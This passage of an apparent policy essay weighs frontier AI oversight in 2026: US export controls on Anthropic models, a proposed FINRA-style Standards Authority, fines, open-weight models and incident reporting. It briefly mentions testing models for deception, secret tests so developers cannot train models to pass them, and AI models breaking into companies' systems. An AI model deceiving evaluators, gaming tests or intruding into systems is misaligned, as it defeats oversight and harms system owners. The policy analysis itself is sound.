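Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, mainly because of what happened after the order. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them for 19 days. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and the wider launch waited until the administration approved it in July. Conner had made the case more fully in *The Trump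 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by his employer, the liberal think tank Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that a government that sets the standard, picks the early users and approves the launch date is doing what a licensing authority does. After the government had punished Anthropic, the next company had good reason to comply.

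The description fits the launch of GPT-5.6 better than the written order. OpenAI complied without a formal command, which left little for a court to review. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Two cases don't establish how the government treats every model. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, given the model's hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, however, suggests that the administration was using the law against a company it had been feuding with, and calls the result arbitrary licensing after the fact.

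Critics of the arrangement mostly don't object to the government testing models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order has the right structure but should have been mandatory. De Mooy wants a time limit on each review, after which the company could release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal, and published criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that receive early access. These rules would restrain the government as well as the companies, and a purely voluntary framework provides none of them.

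### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body on 14 July 2026 in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

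Under the proposal, a model would count as frontier if it scored high enough on benchmarks that the body kept up to date. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. The body would test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. It would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown.

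Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026). The White House considered a version under the SEC, but a draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without government oversight and launch by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which cites a report in The Information. OpenAI had already confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body.

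The Authority would write voluntary safety and security standards, support outside testing before release, standardise how companies report incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also decide which models count as frontier. According to Sina's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic拟成立AI安全标准机构，最快年底启动* (2026), the founders had not yet settled who may join, whether the Authority would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with existing regulators. They also had not set out what it could do to a company that ignored its standards.

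The industry already has one joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* lists its mandates as identifying good practices, supporting research and helping companies and governments share information. These mandates do not include passing or failing members' models. The Forum admits companies that can build or deploy frontier models and have a record of taking safety seriously (*Membership*).

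| Body | Who has to take part | Government overseer | Power over a company that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nearly all US brokerage firms, by law | SEC | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business |
| Hassabis's proposal | Nobody at first, later anyone selling a frontier model in the US | A federal agency | Could keep the model off the US market |
| Standards Authority, as planned | Nobody | None | Undecided |
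| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | None | None in its mandates |

The planned Authority no longer has compulsory membership or the power to penalise, the two features that give FINRA its force. A developer could leave the Authority and carry on selling its models, whereas a broker expelled by FINRA has to stop dealing with the public. The Authority may still be useful, because common test methods and qualified auditors are scarce. But until it can penalise developers, it will be closer to a more ambitious version of the Frontier Model Forum than to FINRA.

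### Expertise and enforcement

Supporters of self-regulation argue that legislatures are too slow. Hassabis would update his tests about every three months, whereas the RAISE Act will take effect 18 months after New York's legislature first passed it. The companies also employ many of the people who understand the models best. According to Kahn, David Sacks, who has generally opposed technology regulation, saw merit in Hassabis's proposal and preferred it to direct government regulation. Londono, at the Cato Institute, also welcomed the Accord's steps towards self-regulation.

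FINRA's record gives reason to doubt that the Authority would be effective, especially since the Authority would lack legal powers that FINRA has. Kahn cites a consultancy which found that, in the first year FINRA could label high-risk brokers "restricted", it labelled none, although at least 13 firms seemed to qualify. FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, concludes that "self-regulation is not viable" for technology companies.

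Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understands the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wants a precise plan for making it mandatory, along with independent audits. Hassabis's essay offers part of such a plan, since he proposes making the tests compulsory once they work, but it sets no date. The companies' later plan has no government partner that could make it mandatory.

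Expert test design is compatible with legal enforcement. A law could require developers to pass the current version of a test, set consequences for companies that skip it, and leave a specialist body to design and update it. That would keep most of the speed Hassabis wants, provided that someone other than the developers has the final say on the pass mark.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes a more gradual approach, in which the state first requires companies to publish information and then uses it as evidence for later rules. That made sense in 2025, when lawmakers knew little about what happened inside these companies. After the break-ins of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold wants companies to be required to report incidents and the government to be able to investigate them.

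### When breaking a rule pays

Competition can push a careful company to cut its testing short, and it led Anthropic to make its promise to pause conditional. This pressure is the main argument for law, and some of the companies make it themselves. Coin Insider reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, and for government power to block or reverse a release. In September he called for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him.

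A law solves this problem only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. Suppose Heron's developer has $10 billion a year in revenue and would make an extra $50 million by skipping a month of tests that its own framework requires.

| Highest fine for one violation | Amount | The same amount as revenue | Chance of paying that would make skipping the tests unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | About 53 minutes | None is high enough |
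| EU (3% of turnover) | $300 million | About 11 days | Above 1 in 6 |

The chance in the last column is the gain divided by the fine, so for Europe it is 50/300, or one in six. In real cases, a Californian court might count several violations, European officials might impose far less than the maximum, and a scandal could cost either company more than the fine. But a company this large could treat a single Californian penalty as a minor expense, as Bennett says some brokers treat FINRA's fines.

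Jensen Huang of Nvidia disputes that the danger calls for urgent action. He says predictions of AI destroying humanity are "not grounded on science" and irresponsible to make. Trump has called such warnings hoaxes. The strongest reply is that the case for requiring companies to test models and report break-ins doesn't depend on the worst predictions. AI models entered several companies' systems in 2026, and the owners of those systems had good reason to want to know promptly.

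### Rules written by the largest companies

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write the rules, who should have a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

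His concern is reasonable, because three competitors would decide which models count as frontier, which tests those models face and who may audit them. They could choose tests that suit their own methods, or reporting rules that only a company with hundreds of compliance staff could meet. Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this by putting independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, and by exempting models below the frontier. The two state laws protect smaller companies more directly by applying most duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

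Under a revenue test, though, a small company with a generous investor could train a very dangerous model before selling anything and escape most of the duties. A fairer rule might apply the same basic tests to every model with dangerous abilities and vary only the paperwork by company size.

Money is the other way large companies can gain influence. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They propose that neutral funders pay for writing the standards, AI companies pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions run the tests. Companies would commit both funds and access to models for several years at a time, so that they couldn't withdraw either after a bad result. This design answers Gomez better than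 a few independent board seats would, but it still needs a neutral source of funding for the standards.

### Open models

Laws that let officials recall a model work badly once its weights are public, so tests before release matter more for an open model than for one that a company can switch off. Khawam (2026) says in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only if they apply at the right places.

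They could also discourage companies from publishing weights at all, because the developer of an open model may have to show that it is safe even without safeguards. Hassabis would apply his framework only to frontier models, whether open or closed. European law similarly excuses open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. Most researchers and start-ups would lose little under such a rule, because the models they publish are rarely among the most capable.

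American courts may not allow even this much. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Congress could probably expand that room somewhat with a carefully written statute, but it can't override the Constitution.

### National laws and a global industry

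Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary Accord, but both have resisted new regulation. Meta refused to sign the European code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. That September, Meta set up a political group to support state candidates who favour lighter rules for AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that regulation by individual states would bring the industry to a halt and endanger national security.

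Trump signed an order against burdensome state AI laws the same month, partly because they form a "patchwork" (DWT (2025)). That is true of state AI laws in general but less so of California's and New York's. New York copied much of California's text, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's normal 15-day deadline. According to PolicyRisk, New York's office can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, although developers must still send the office the same reports. A single federal law would be simpler still, but if the state laws were overridden first, nothing would replace them until Congress acted.

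Kaplan's objection is harder to dismiss, because the code is more detailed than the Act. But Meta still has to obey the Act, and without the code it must find its own way to show that it does. Because it refused to sign, Meta may face more legal uncertainty than the companies that signed.

Rules in one country can also help rivals elsewhere. RANE warned in June that American limits on releases could give Chinese developers a victory. The concern is realistic, because in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best American models. Kahn replies that a condition for selling in the United States would bind foreign companies too. Other countries might then rely on the American decision, as many already do with the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions on medicines. However, a sales rule would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its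 own army.

Nguyen and colleagues expect that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will also be reluctant to accept an American body as the judge if American companies pay for it, and they propose reserving seats on it for allied governments. They also warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Twenty-one countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September, but agreeing on a common test would be more useful to companies and regulators than another joint statement.

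### Sorting the promises

A promise seems best suited to law if a company gains by breaking it and outsiders can tell whether it has. Industry rules suit technical details that change every few months.

| Promise | Where it seems to belong | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Law | Silence protects the company's reputation |
| Give auditors access to records | Law | A company can otherwise withdraw access after a bad finding |
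| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Law, with minimum contents | A company that writes its own duty can make it weak |
| Choose tests and pass marks | A standards body under public oversight | Tests go out of date quickly |
| Warn rivals of a technical fault | Industry rules, with legal protection for sharing | Hours can matter |
| Stop or withdraw a dangerous model | Law, with time limits and appeals | Neither rivals nor officials should hold this power without rules |
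| Keep risk below a numerical limit | Neither yet | Estimates differ too widely to enforce one |

Incident reporting is the easiest requirement to defend. It doesn't delay a launch, it can't favour one model design over another, and it asks little of companies with nothing to report. California and New York could improve their laws with little added burden by also requiring companies to report thefts of model weights and break-ins that injure nobody.

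Compulsory audits are a harder case, because nobody has settled what auditors should check, and too few people are trained to do it. A law requiring full audits next year might mostly produce certificates that reassure people without good evidence. Lawmakers could start by giving qualified auditors a right of access and requiring companies to publish a summary of the findings, then set standards that companies must pass as the methods improve. Nguyen and colleagues are similarly cautious about tests, and would have the new body certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's results at one moment. They would also have it acknowledge that its early evaluations are provisional.
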